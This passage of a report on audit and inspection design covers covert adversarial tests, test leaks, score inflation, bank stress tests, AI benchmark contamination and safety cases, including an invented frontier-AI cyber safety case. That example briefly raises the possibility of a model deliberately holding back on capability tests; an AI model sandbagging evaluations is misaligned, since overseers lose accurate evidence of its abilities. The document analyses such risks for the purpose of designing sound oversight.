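On this evidence, unannounced visits are worth having where a bad result has consequences and the assessor can see or measure the faults directly. They need not cause much disruption, since the Danish surveyors reported no practical difficulties at the hospitals they visited unannounced, and staff there were mostly positive about the visits. Where results carry no consequences, surprise probably adds little, because few organisations will have prepared specially for a visit. The case for surprise back-checks on the auditors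 is somewhat stronger, although these have been shown to work only as part of the Gujarat package.

Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle the question for hospitals, which is to assign them at random to announced or unannounced surveys for several years, tell them which system they are under, and count the results towards accreditation. Scanlan and colleagues are studying Australia's new system at two hospitals run by a single health service, from 12 months before the first short-notice visit to six months after it. They have no comparison group, so they will find it hard to separate the effect of short notice from other changes during those 18 months.

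## Covert and adversarial tests of safeguards

Staff soon recognise an unannounced inspector, but they learn of a covert test only after it ends, if at all. Most covert security tests are also adversarial, meaning the testers try to make the safeguards fail.

A checklist auditor checks whether a company meets a requirement, such as daily log review. An adversarial auditor starts from a harm, such as a thief copying card numbers, looks for any way to cause it, and reports whether the safeguards held. The attack may exploit something that no requirement mentions, or combine several small weaknesses that each look harmless alone. Verizon's testers, for example, reached Target's checkout lanes through a deli scale, which few checklists would have required an auditor to examine.

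Adversarial testers can find weaknesses that the standard omits or that forged records conceal. But they learn only about the attacks they try, whereas a checklist auditor looks at every requirement, at least superficially.

### A simulated attack on a bank

TIBER-EU is a European scheme for simulated attacks on banks and other financial firms. De Nederlandsche Bank's *DNB oversees cyber resilience tests* traces it to a 2016 Dutch project, which the European Central Bank (ECB) adopted in 2018. Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required the financial firms that regulators select to undergo such a test at least every three years, on the live systems behind their critical functions. *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* (Tuominen, 2026) reports that the ECB had notified more than 80 banking groups of this requirement by March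 2026.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the stages:

1. The regulator notifies the bank, which has up to six months to prepare. The bank forms a small control team, and apart from some senior managers nobody else there should know about the test. The team lists the critical functions to include, usually no more than ten, and sets a target for the testers on each system involved, such as altering payment records. The regulator must approve the list.
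2. An outside intelligence firm spends four to six weeks studying who might attack the bank and what they could learn about it, such as leaked passwords. The control team then picks at least three scenarios. Between them, these must threaten the availability of a service, the accuracy of data and the confidentiality of information.
3. Testers attack the bank for at least 12 weeks, while its security staff respond as they would to a real intruder. The testers can change their methods as they go. If they get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to the internal network, and must record it.
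4. The control team tells the security staff about the test. Both sides write up what they did and noticed, then go through the attack together step by step. They also discuss what the testers could have done with more time.
5. The bank writes a repair plan that gives the root causes of the weaknesses, the people responsible for fixing them and the expected completion dates. The regulator reviews the plan.

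An ordinary penetration test often looks for technical flaws in a single system. A 12-week covert attack also tests whether staff notice and act on alarms, which Target failed to do.

At the end, the regulator issues an attestation that confirms only that the bank carried out the test properly. The ECB gives no pass or fail, so a bank can receive the attestation even if the testers reached every target, and customers can't use it to judge whether the bank is secure. But a bank has less reason to cheat when there is no grade. Its supervisors still see the results and the repair plan, so a bad performance may have consequences.

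Banks choose and pay their testers, which creates the same conflict of interest as in other audits. The ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) limits this conflict by barring the large banks it supervises from using their own staff as testers and by letting the regulator's test manager object to the firm a bank has picked. But testers are not assigned at random, as auditors were in the Gujarat study, so a bank could still favour a firm known for gentle attacks.

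### Airport screening in 2015

In 2015 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security tested passenger screening at eight airports. Testers posed as passengers and tried to carry potential weapons through the checkpoints. According to ABC News' *Undercover DHS Tests Find Widespread Security Failures*, screeners failed 67 of the 70 tests.

ABC News got that figure from officials briefed on the results. The official summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *Covert Testing of the Transportation Security Administration's Passenger Screening Technologies and Processes* (2015), withholds the number of tests and the results. In *TSA* (2015), his testimony to Congress, Inspector General Roth called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent across every airport. His description fits the reported figure but doesn't confirm it.

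If the figure is right, screeners missed about 96 percent of the items. Treating the 70 tests as a random sample gives an uncertainty range of about 88 to 99 percent, so 70 tests are enough to show that screening usually failed. Roth said that the testers were auditors with no special knowledge or training, so skilled attackers would presumably have done at least as well.

Roth blamed a mixture of technology, procedures and human error. In one test that ABC News describes, an alarm went off, as one had at Target, and screeners searched the tester but still missed a fake explosive.

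The tests measured how often screeners catch someone who tries to get through, but could not measure how many attackers stay away because they expect to be caught. Publishing a high failure rate might weaken that deterrent and help attackers, and Roth agreed that the government was right to classify the details. But secrecy also prevents travellers from judging how well screening works.

Finding a weakness covertly also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. The inspector general's office carried out eight covert audits of passenger and baggage screening between 2004 and 2016 (Roth, 2016, *Frustrated Travelers*). The 2014 audit found that the Transportation Security Administration had not improved its screening of checked baggage since a 2009 report, despite an investment of over $550 million. The response in 2015 was much faster. Within 24 hours of seeing preliminary results, the head of its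 parent department summoned the agency's leaders and ordered a plan to correct the faults. Roth had previously complained of a culture that resisted oversight, so the difference may have depended more on who received the results than on how the auditors tested.

### When the test leaks

A covert test is less useful when the people being tested know about it in advance. Guards repeatedly learned about tests beforehand at the Y-12 nuclear site in Tennessee, where the US government stores enriched uranium and dismantles weapons.

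The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) examines a test of the guards at the Y-12 nuclear site on 26 June 2003. The department wanted realistic data from the test for the site's security plan, but shortly beforehand two members of the guard force saw computer simulations of all four attack scenarios. *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*, by the watchdog group POGO, quotes the report's findings that in earlier years guards had learned details such as which building and wall the mock attackers would choose, what they were after and whether they would create a diversion. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* adds that the inspector general found evidence of cheating over two decades, including barricades that guards had set up before tests.

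A security test was compromised again in 2012. After a security breach at Y-12 that July, the Department of Energy ordered a full inspection, which included tests of the guards' knowledge and skills (Friedman, 2012, *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials*). The government emailed the knowledge test to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guards' employer. *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports that it then reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". The government's email was encrypted but included no specific instruction to keep the test secret.

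The document's heading included the words "Test Key". Supervisors said they had not noticed this. Friedman, the department's inspector general, found their claim "not to be credible", Oak Ridge Today reported. He could not prove that they had meant to cheat. Officials had to postpone and rewrite the test, and the guards' employer later lost its contract at the site.

Examiners can also corrupt a test. The Center for Public Integrity's *More fudging on Energy Department guard force tests* describes another of Friedman's reports, on the unit that protects the Energy Secretary. In 2011 and 2012, examiners warned its members about tests, drilled them on the answers and automatically passed them on sections they had not completed.

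The audit firm KPMG benefited from a similar leak. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects a selection of each large firm's audits, found nearly half of the KPMG audits it inspected in 2013 deficient. KPMG then recruited one of the board's supervisors. In *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that he took confidential material with him and kept getting more from a colleague still at the board, and that another board employee leaked inspection plans while seeking a job at KPMG.

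In a later order against KPMG, the SEC found that between 2015 and 2017 senior staff at the firm had improperly obtained the board's lists of audits it planned to inspect and its criteria for choosing them. KPMG paid $50 million to settle these and other charges. FindKnowDo's *Accounting Firm Settles SEC Charges of Using Stolen Data*, a legal summary of the case, reports that the scheme substantially improved the firm's inspection results.

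A leaked inspection list can make a firm's audits look much better than they are. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 400 are deficient, and the regulator plans to inspect 50. It would normally find about 20 deficient. If the firm gets the list and repairs 15 of those 20, the regulator finds five and reports a deficiency rate of 10 percent, though the true rate has fallen only from 40 percent to 38.5 percent. A leaked sample is more misleading than a published one because everyone knows a firm can prepare for a published sample, whereas a regulator unaware of a leak still treats the result as representative.

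The regulator could detect this by choosing some extra audits when it is too late for the firm to change the files. In the example, 20 such audits would contain about eight deficient ones, whereas 20 from the leaked list would contain two. A gap that large would be hard to explain by chance.

TIBER-EU has several protections against leaks, including code names, a small control team and a rule that the team must report any suspected breach. The ECB can then withhold the attestation or order the bank to repeat the test. This gives the team a reason to stay silent about a leak, because reporting it may mean months of extra work. The regulator also cannot hide the test from the whole bank, because someone there must be able to halt the attack if it threatens to crash live systems, and to stop colleagues from calling the police about a tester.

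### What a clean result is worth

Suppose testers attack a safeguard 20 times and it stops them every time. If the safeguard fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)²⁰. By the usual convention, a value of p is too high to be plausible if it would make the result less than 5 percent likely. The highest plausible failure rate is therefore

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Twenty tests without a failure can't rule out a safeguard that fails 14 percent of the time. An attacker who made ten attempts against such a safeguard would have a 78 percent chance of getting through at least once.

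| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | Over 99% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 60 | 5% | 39% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

These figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble the attacks the safeguard will face. If testers use the same method 20 times on a safeguard that always responds to it in the same way, they learn little more than they would from one attempt. The same arithmetic applies to attempts to defeat an AI model's safeguards.

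A bank test may have only three scenarios, so it is almost worthless for estimating a failure rate. But one successful attack is enough to prove that a route exists, and the bank can then close it. Each scenario also involves many steps, and security staff could detect the testers at any of them. A clean result is much weaker evidence than a failure, but most 12-week attacks by good testers are likely to teach a bank something.

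How much a clean test result tells you depends on how good the testers are. Suppose half of all banks have a serious security flaw, which a strong team finds 80 percent of the time and a weak team 20 percent. If the strong team finds nothing, the chance that the bank has a flaw falls from 50 percent to about 17 percent. If the weak team finds nothing, it falls only to about 44 percent. A reader can't tell the two clean reports apart without knowing how good the testers were.

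One way to estimate how many weaknesses testers miss is to plant known ones, as Rahaman and colleagues did in their online shop, and count how many the testers find. Another is to send in two teams that don't communicate. If one finds ten weaknesses, the other finds eight, and four appear on both lists, a rough estimate of the total is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The teams have found 14 between them, which suggests that about six remain. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones.

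Even excellent testers work under limits that criminals don't face. TIBER-EU forbids them to bribe, threaten or blackmail employees, and a real attacker may have many more months to prepare. The control team can partly make up for this by giving the testers a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network, so that they can find out what an intruder could do from there without spending weeks getting in. The result then depends less on the testers' luck in getting in, but it no longer shows whether the bank would have kept a real attacker out.

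The ECB describes the tests as snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments. A bank's systems may change greatly in the three years between tests. An annual audit is more frequent, but staff know when it is coming. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) notes that security staff who knew about a test would probably be more alert than usual.

Covert attacks are also a poor way to find basic faults. De Nederlandsche Bank and Deutsche Bundesbank's *When Will My Entity Learn the Most from a TIBER Test?* advises that a firm needs a base level of security before it can benefit from such a test. If a company has many basic faults, expensive testers may get in through the first one they find and report little about the others. A checklist would find more of them for less money.

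## Tests whose content changes

Checklists make basic faults easy to find, but an organisation that faces the same checklist every year learns to pass it. Its score rises, and an assessor who sees only the score can't tell how much of the rise reflects real improvement. The assessor can find out by switching to a new test of the same thing and seeing how far the score falls.

### Pupils who met an unfamiliar test

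Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, studied a change of test in a large, high-poverty urban school district in the US. Until 1986 the district gave its third-grade pupils (aged about eight or nine) a commercial multiple-choice test that the researchers call Test C. In 1987 it switched to a similar one, Test B. The district published each school's results, so teachers had reason to care about them. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C again, to 840 pupils in 36 schools.

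The scores below are in years and months of schooling. An average American third-grader tested in spring scores 3.7, so 4.3 is six months ahead.

| Year | Test | Maths score of the median school |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | C, last year of regular use | 4.25 |
| 1987 | B, first year | 3.7 |
| 1990 | B, fourth year | 4.3 |
| 1990 | C, given again by the researchers | 3.8 |

The published scores dipped and then fully recovered, but on Test C the schools had slipped by about four months since 1986. Test C also compared pupils with an older, weaker national sample, and correcting for that lowers the last Test C figure to 3.7, six months below the Test B result from the same year. The part of a score that doesn't carry over to another test of the same subject is called *score inflation*. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C than on Test B, and one scored more than three years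 lower.

Lack of effort on a test that didn't count explains little of the gap. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a second version of Test B, with new questions in the same style, and their scores were within a month of their official ones.

This check suggests that changing the questions may not be enough to prevent inflation. The pupils did well on new questions as long as these resembled the old ones. An assessor who had only swapped questions within Test B would have found almost no inflation, although practice from the first sitting may have hidden a small effect.

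The researchers also wrote their own test with open-ended questions. To adjust for the fact that any pupil might find such questions harder, they compared it with Test B in two other districts, where schools had no reason to prepare for Test B. After this adjustment, pupils still scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading than on the official test.

The reading results were less consistent. The median school did about as well on Test C as on Test B, but reading scores on Test B had risen by only a month since 1987, so there may have been little inflation to find.

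All this comes from one year group in one district. Phelps's critique *Source of Lake Wobegon* complains that Koretz and colleagues identified neither the district nor the tests, which makes the work hard to check. The researchers had promised confidentiality because districts feared the political consequences, and one district still withdrew a few weeks before testing. Their results show that a familiar test can overstate achievement, but they did not study whether changing tests regularly would have led to better teaching.

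### Cars that recognised the test

In a laboratory emissions test, a car runs on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that detected this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. Volkswagen admitted fitting the software, which ran the emission controls fully during the test and weakened them in ordinary driving. Researchers at West Virginia University had already used portable instruments to test two Volkswagen models on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxide emissions many times the legal limit.

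The European Union added emissions tests on public roads from 2017. Traffic, hills and weather differ on every drive, so software has no fixed pattern to detect. A new laboratory schedule might have exposed Volkswagen's software once, but the company could then have updated the software to recognise that schedule too. The varying conditions on the road also make the results less precise. Regulators let cars emit more on the road than in the laboratory, partly to allow for errors in the portable equipment.

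### Bank stress tests

The Federal Reserve, America's central bank, has tried for years to keep its annual stress test of large banks unpredictable, while the banks have pressed it to explain how it scores them. Each year it invents a severe recession and estimates how much each bank would lose, to check that the banks have enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, describes the first test in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025). In 2009, during the financial crisis, regulators told 10 of the 19 institutions tested to raise a combined $75 billion.

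The hypothetical recession in the Federal Reserve's bank stress test changes every year. In the 2026 version, unemployment peaks at 10 percent, house prices fall by about 30 percent and commercial property prices fall by 39 percent, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). The Federal Reserve publishes this scenario, then uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses on loans and investments. Until recently, it kept the full details of those models secret.

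Since 2020, the law has required each bank to hold an extra buffer equal to the fall in its capital ratio projected by the test plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 percent. If a bank's ratio would fall from 12 to 9 percent and its dividends come to half a percentage point, the buffer is 3.5 percent. A better test result can therefore free billions of dollars to pay to shareholders.

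#### Why the models were secret

The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Disclosure of the Models* (2019) explains why the Fed decided to publish some equations, key variables and loss rates for made-up loan portfolios, but not full details. With full details, a bank could rearrange its business to improve its result without reducing its risk. If every bank moved into the assets that the models treated leniently, one shock could hurt them all. Banks might also copy the Fed's models instead of developing their own, and so miss risks specific to their own business.

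Banks found ways to game the test without the full models, because they could easily guess that the scenario would be a deep recession. Barr describes how, in the late 2010s, some bought cheap, short-term financial contracts that would pay out in such a recession. On paper, the contracts cut some banks' losses by billions, but renewing them in a real downturn would have become prohibitively expensive. Supervisors eventually dealt with the problem.

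Before the financial crisis, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two giant American mortgage companies, had their own official stress test, which suggests what full disclosure might do. When the Federal Reserve invited comments in December 2017 on a proposal that became its 2019 disclosures, one response blamed full disclosure for making the mortgage companies' test ineffective. Barr emphasizes instead that the test had become formulaic and missed growing risks. If he is right, a regulator could safely publish its models as long as it kept improving them. The dispute is partly about whether public consultation leaves enough time to do so.

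#### Had the results become predictable?

Changing the scenario each year may have changed the test less than it seemed. *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?* (Glasserman and Tangirala, 2015) compared results for the 18 banks that took part in the 2012, 2013 and 2014 tests. Projected losses on each type of loan in 2013 and 2014 had a correlation of 0.99.

That figure exaggerates the pattern, because a bank with ten times as many loans will tend to lose about ten times as much money in any recession. Comparing losses as a percentage of loans removes the effect of size and gives a correlation of 0.74, or 0.90 without one extreme figure. Between 2012 and 2013, the correlation had been 0.58, or 0.84 without the same figure. Results were therefore fairly predictable and becoming more so, though two pairs of years are a short record.

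Stronger evidence comes from 2014, when the Federal Reserve published banks' projected losses under two different recessions. Each recession specified 28 economic variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have hurt banks in very different ways. But nearly every bank's losses in the harsher recession were a simple multiple of its losses in the milder one, sometimes plus a constant. Bank of America's were a little over 25 percent higher across all types of loan. Regulators learned almost nothing from the second scenario that they couldn't have worked out from the first. Like the second version of Test B, it had new numbers but tested much the same thing.

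A bank's loans change slowly, so even a sound test should give similar results from one year to the next. Predictable results therefore don't prove that banks were gaming the test. Glasserman and Tangirala accept this, but point out that real crises are much less predictable. They worry that a routine test encourages banks to prepare for that particular test and take risks elsewhere. Their simplest remedy is to make the two scenarios different in kind. They also suggest adding more scenarios, or modeling how one bank's trouble spreads to the rest.

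#### The banks' objection and the new rules

Banks had long complained that the hidden models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results, according to Hintze (2026), writing for the risk managers' association GARP. The Financial Services Forum, which represents large banks, adds that different but reasonable modelling choices can lead to very different results. This objection is stronger than the general complaint about hidden criteria, since a bank that must hold billions more in capital because of a doubtful assumption can't challenge that assumption without seeing it. Trade groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the secrecy broke the federal law on how agencies make rules, according to Mondaq's *Federal Reserve requests comment on proposal to enhance the transparency and accountability*.

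The Federal Reserve gave way in stages, first publishing its models in October 2025 and inviting comments on them, on its rules for designing scenarios and on the 2026 scenarios. In February 2026 it adopted scenarios much like those it had proposed and froze banks' buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider the comments on its models (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the June 2026 test, the banks' combined capital fell by less than in any other test since the 2020 reform, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026).

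On 30 September 2026 the board voted six to one to make the changes permanent (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). It will now consult the public every year on its scenarios and on major changes to its models. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report by Bao, adds that each buffer will depend on the average of a bank's last two results from 2028. It also reports that banks with large trading businesses will face two market shocks, and the one that causes the larger loss will count.

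The Federal Reserve expects the changes to make capital requirements about 50 percent less volatile, and simple arithmetic gives the same figure for averaging. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are a bank's results in three successive years, the change in the two-year average is

(x₂ + x₃)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

If the yearly fluctuations are independent, this is typically half as large as the change from x₂ to x₃. The drawback is that if a bank suddenly takes more risk, its requirement will rise by only half of the full amount after the first test.

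Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, makes his fullest case in his *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He expects that banks will object only to the parts of the models that raise their requirements, and that successive consultations will therefore weaken the test. He also calculates that the proposed changes to three of the models would have made capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test look about one percentage point higher, worth roughly $115 billion. In its proposal, the Federal Reserve said a change to a fourth model, which projects banks' income, would largely offset this, but Barr doubted that the offset would last.

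There is little evidence yet on who is right. The first consultation on scenarios drew five comments, according to the Federal Reserve's *Review of Comments on Proposed 2026 Stress Test Scenarios*. The consultation changed little and showed no sign of the pressure Barr fears. But one round is too little to judge by, and the models matter more than the scenarios. Barr says the proposal conceded that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much.

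The Federal Reserve could measure how much improvement is specific to the published test as Koretz and colleagues did, by running a secret scenario each year alongside the published one. Suppose both produce losses of $500 billion today. If in three years the published scenario produces losses of $400 billion and an equally severe secret one produces $480 billion, then $20 billion of the $100 billion improvement reflects banks becoming safer in general, and the other $80 billion is specific to the published test.

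Barr proposes separating the test from the requirement. Public regulations would set most buffers, and the stress test would mainly inform supervisors. In his view, the Federal Reserve would then have no legal duty to publish its models and could vary the scenarios freely. Banks would also have less to gain from gaming the test. Fixed rules would fit each bank's risks less closely, so Barr would let the board impose individual requirements in exceptional cases.

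### AI benchmarks that wore out

AI developers compare models on benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, which can stop being useful within months. In SWE-bench Verified, a model must fix faults in real software, and automatic tests check the result. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Some of the problems had appeared in the models' training data. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions, so a higher score could partly reflect better recall of the particular answers the tests accepted.

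ARC-AGI is a series of reasoning tests that gets a new version when models catch up with the old one. Version 2 consists of puzzles whose rules the solver must work out from a few examples, while version 3 uses interactive environments.

| Version | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) and 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) on the standard setup |

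The early scores are from Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The later scores are from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (both 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 100 percent on version 3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

Designers deliberately choose tasks that current models find hard, so low scores on a new version don't show that scores on the old one were inflated. The rapid rise in scores afterwards doesn't prove that developers merely prepared for the test, since AI models improved greatly at many other tasks in the same months. Distinguishing preparation from general improvement would take a third test of similar difficulty that developers had never seen. People could solve all of version 3's environments at launch, so the models' low scores were not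 due to impossible tasks.

These benchmarks measure capability, not safety. A model that solves every environment in ARC-AGI-3 may still help a user build a weapon. But the benchmarks do suggest how often safety tests may need revision. ARC-AGI-3 went from almost unsolved to mostly solved in eight months. If an assessor revised a similar test of AI models every three years, as the PCI Security Standards Council might revise a card standard, the test would be outdated for most of that time.

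### Costs of changing the test

Small changes to a test are easy to make, but the second version of Test B and the second 2014 recession suggest that they may expose little score inflation. A test that differs more can expose more, but its scores are harder to compare with earlier ones. When the school district's maths scores fell in 1987, a parent could not have known how much of the fall was due to unfamiliar questions, a stronger comparison group or worse teaching. If a safety rating fell from 80 to 70 after the test changed, the fall would be just as hard to interpret, and the company could always blame the new test.

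New items are also less reliable, because assessors discover faulty questions partly by using them. Even SWE-bench Verified, a heavily used benchmark, turned out to contain many faulty tests. If an assessor retires items before anyone has found their faults, companies may lose marks for correct work. Testing items on volunteers first helps, but each trial could leak them.

Changes to the requirements themselves also burden companies. Verizon partly blamed the transition to a new version of PCI DSS for the drop in full compliance in 2023. The burden is much smaller if the requirements stay the same and only the checks change. A company that must keep its logs secure loses little when an auditor examines a different server, but having to replace its logging system every year would leave it less money for other safety work. When a requirement must change, phasing it in gives companies time to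 adapt. The Federal Reserve has spread the effect of major changes to its models over two years.

### Linking old and new versions

An assessor can make scores somewhat comparable from year to year by keeping a core of the test the same and rotating the rest. Suppose 20 checks stay the same and the assessor draws another 20 from a large pool each year. If a company's score on the core rises from 70 to 95 percent while its score on the rotating checks stays at 70, most of the rise is probably specific to the core. Publishing the two scores separately would let readers see this.

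With 20 checks of one company, a score of 70 percent has a margin of error of about 20 points. Pooled across 20 companies, the margin shrinks to about 4.5 points. An assessor could therefore detect inflation across an industry well before proving it at a particular firm. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so an assessor there would need more checks per company.

Items that appear in both versions can also show whether a new test is harder. If a company scores 80 percent on the old items and 68 percent on the new ones, the new items may be 12 points harder, or the company may have rehearsed the old ones. Testing a second company that had no chance to rehearse can separate these explanations. If it scores 75 percent on the old items and 73 percent on the new ones, the new items are about 2 points harder, and rehearsal probably accounts for the other 10 points of the first company's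 drop. Koretz and colleagues used other school districts for the same purpose.

Without such a comparison, rehearsed items can make the link misleading. The assessor would conclude that the new test was 12 points harder and raise everyone's scores to compensate, carrying the old inflation into the new version. The linking items should therefore stay secret for as long as the assessor uses them, though an independent reviewer could check them for faults during that time.

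## Safety cases and assessors who judge substance

An assessor who changes a test still has to think of everything worth testing. A safety case moves that work to the company, which must explain in writing why its system is safe. The assessor then looks for flaws in the explanation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique of safety cases for AI, quotes a standard definition: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

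Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that the argument in a safety case must be about outcomes. A company has to show that its system is safe enough, not just that the design follows a standard or that the company used the latest tests.

### A small safety case

Suppose a developer wants to release an AI model as a public chatbot. The developer's top claim is that the release won't enable amateurs to break into company networks, and it divides this claim into three sub-claims. This invented example is a much simplified version of the kind of argument set out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024).

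| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs can't break in without help to find a weakness and write an attack program | Interviews with security experts | Amateurs have no easier way in | Many intruders simply use stolen passwords |
| The model can't give that help | It solved 2 of 40 test tasks | The tasks are no harder than real attacks | Real networks are often easier to attack than the test systems |
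| The tests showed the best the model can do | Two engineers spent three weeks trying to raise its score | The model did not hold back, and users won't find better methods | With a tool that lets it run code and try again, the model solves 15 tasks |

If all three sub-claims are true, the top claim follows, because amateurs need skilled help and the chatbot can't provide it.

Engineers call a doubt of this kind a defeater. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as an amateur who has already broken into a network with the chatbot's help. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance if faulty scoring software marked working attack programs as failures. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on whether the evidence supports the claim, for instance if the model did fail 38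 tasks but the tasks were unlike real attacks.

This argument holds only if all three sub-claims are true. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 73 percent. With ten sub-claims, it would be about 35 percent. These calculations are a useful warning against long arguments, but the 90 percent is a guess. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in a safety case gives trustworthy results.

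### Two assessors read the same case

An assessor who checks only form would pass the chatbot case in an afternoon, after confirming that the developer has stated a top claim, attached evidence to each sub-claim, listed its assumptions and signed the document.

An assessor who judges substance would start with the assumptions. She might look up how amateurs have broken into networks before, find that some used stolen passwords, and ask why the developer left that method out. She might also give the model a tool for running code and repeat the 40 tasks herself. If the model then solved 15, she would reject the case unless the developer could explain why a model that solves 15 is still safe.

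An assessor can reject a safety case without concluding that the system is dangerous, because the system may be harmless even if the developer's argument that it is safe is bad. If she approves a bad argument because she privately thinks the system is safe, the developer learns that the argument doesn't matter.

Judging substance has drawbacks that checking form avoids. The assessor needs expertise, access to the system and several weeks. Two good assessors may also disagree, and the company loses the protection of fixed criteria.

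### Piper Alpha and Nimrod

In 1988 a gas leak on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea led to explosions that killed 165 crew members and two rescuers. After a public inquiry led by Lord Cullen, a judge, Britain began to require a safety case from the operator of each offshore installation. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in *Changing Business as Usual*, describes the principle behind safety cases as making operators themselves responsible for safe operation at all times. Shell, which adopted the method voluntarily in the United States, told the commission that its safety cases cover the hazards on a rig, the barriers against each hazard, and the people who keep those barriers working.

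Operators could still let their equipment decay. In 2003 a gas line ruptured on BP's Forties Alpha platform and flooded it with methane. The day was windy and nothing produced a spark, so the gas did not ignite. BP admitted breaking the law by letting pipes corrode.

The best-documented failure of a safety case involved the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined the causes on behalf of the British government. The defence company BAE Systems had drawn up the safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence, and another company, QinetiQ, had acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* in the London Review of Books.

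BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards in its Nimrod safety case "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". These included the risk of a catastrophic fire around one of the aircraft's ducts (extracts in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*). Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He concluded that a careful one would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*).

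He traced the failure to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the case thought they already knew its conclusion, so they treated the job as paperwork. But 30 years of flying is weak evidence against a rare accident. By the arithmetic used earlier for clean test results, a fleet could go 30 years without a particular kind of accident even if the chance of one were nearly 10 percent a year. The aircraft had also aged, and engineers had modified it for refuelling in the air, so its early record was a poor guide to its current risks.

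A strict check of form might have stopped this case, since anyone could have counted the open hazards. But it would have worked only once, because a company that knew assessors counted open hazards could close them all on paper.

In *Zen and safety cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) lists the habits that produced what he calls "paper safety". Officials routinely outsourced safety cases to industry, and the people who operated the equipment had little say. The safety cases were long and obscurely worded, and their writers searched old documents instead of examining how the equipment had aged. Auditors checked only the process, and the finished documents sat on shelves.

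His remedies dealt with responsibility as well as documents. He wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that authors would start by looking for dangers. Renaming them is easy but may change little. He also proposed more substantial structural changes: an independent military airworthiness authority, a new system of duty holders who answer for safety, and a different approach to safety cases. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations (Haddon-Cave's statement *Nimrod Review* (2009)). The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* later checked the government's progress one recommendation at a time. An auditor using that method can easily confirm that an authority exists, but will find it much harder to confirm that engineers have stopped assuming their aircraft are safe.

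Lord Cullen had given a similar warning in his later inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. He said safety cases were meant as "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

### Does the format itself cause bias?

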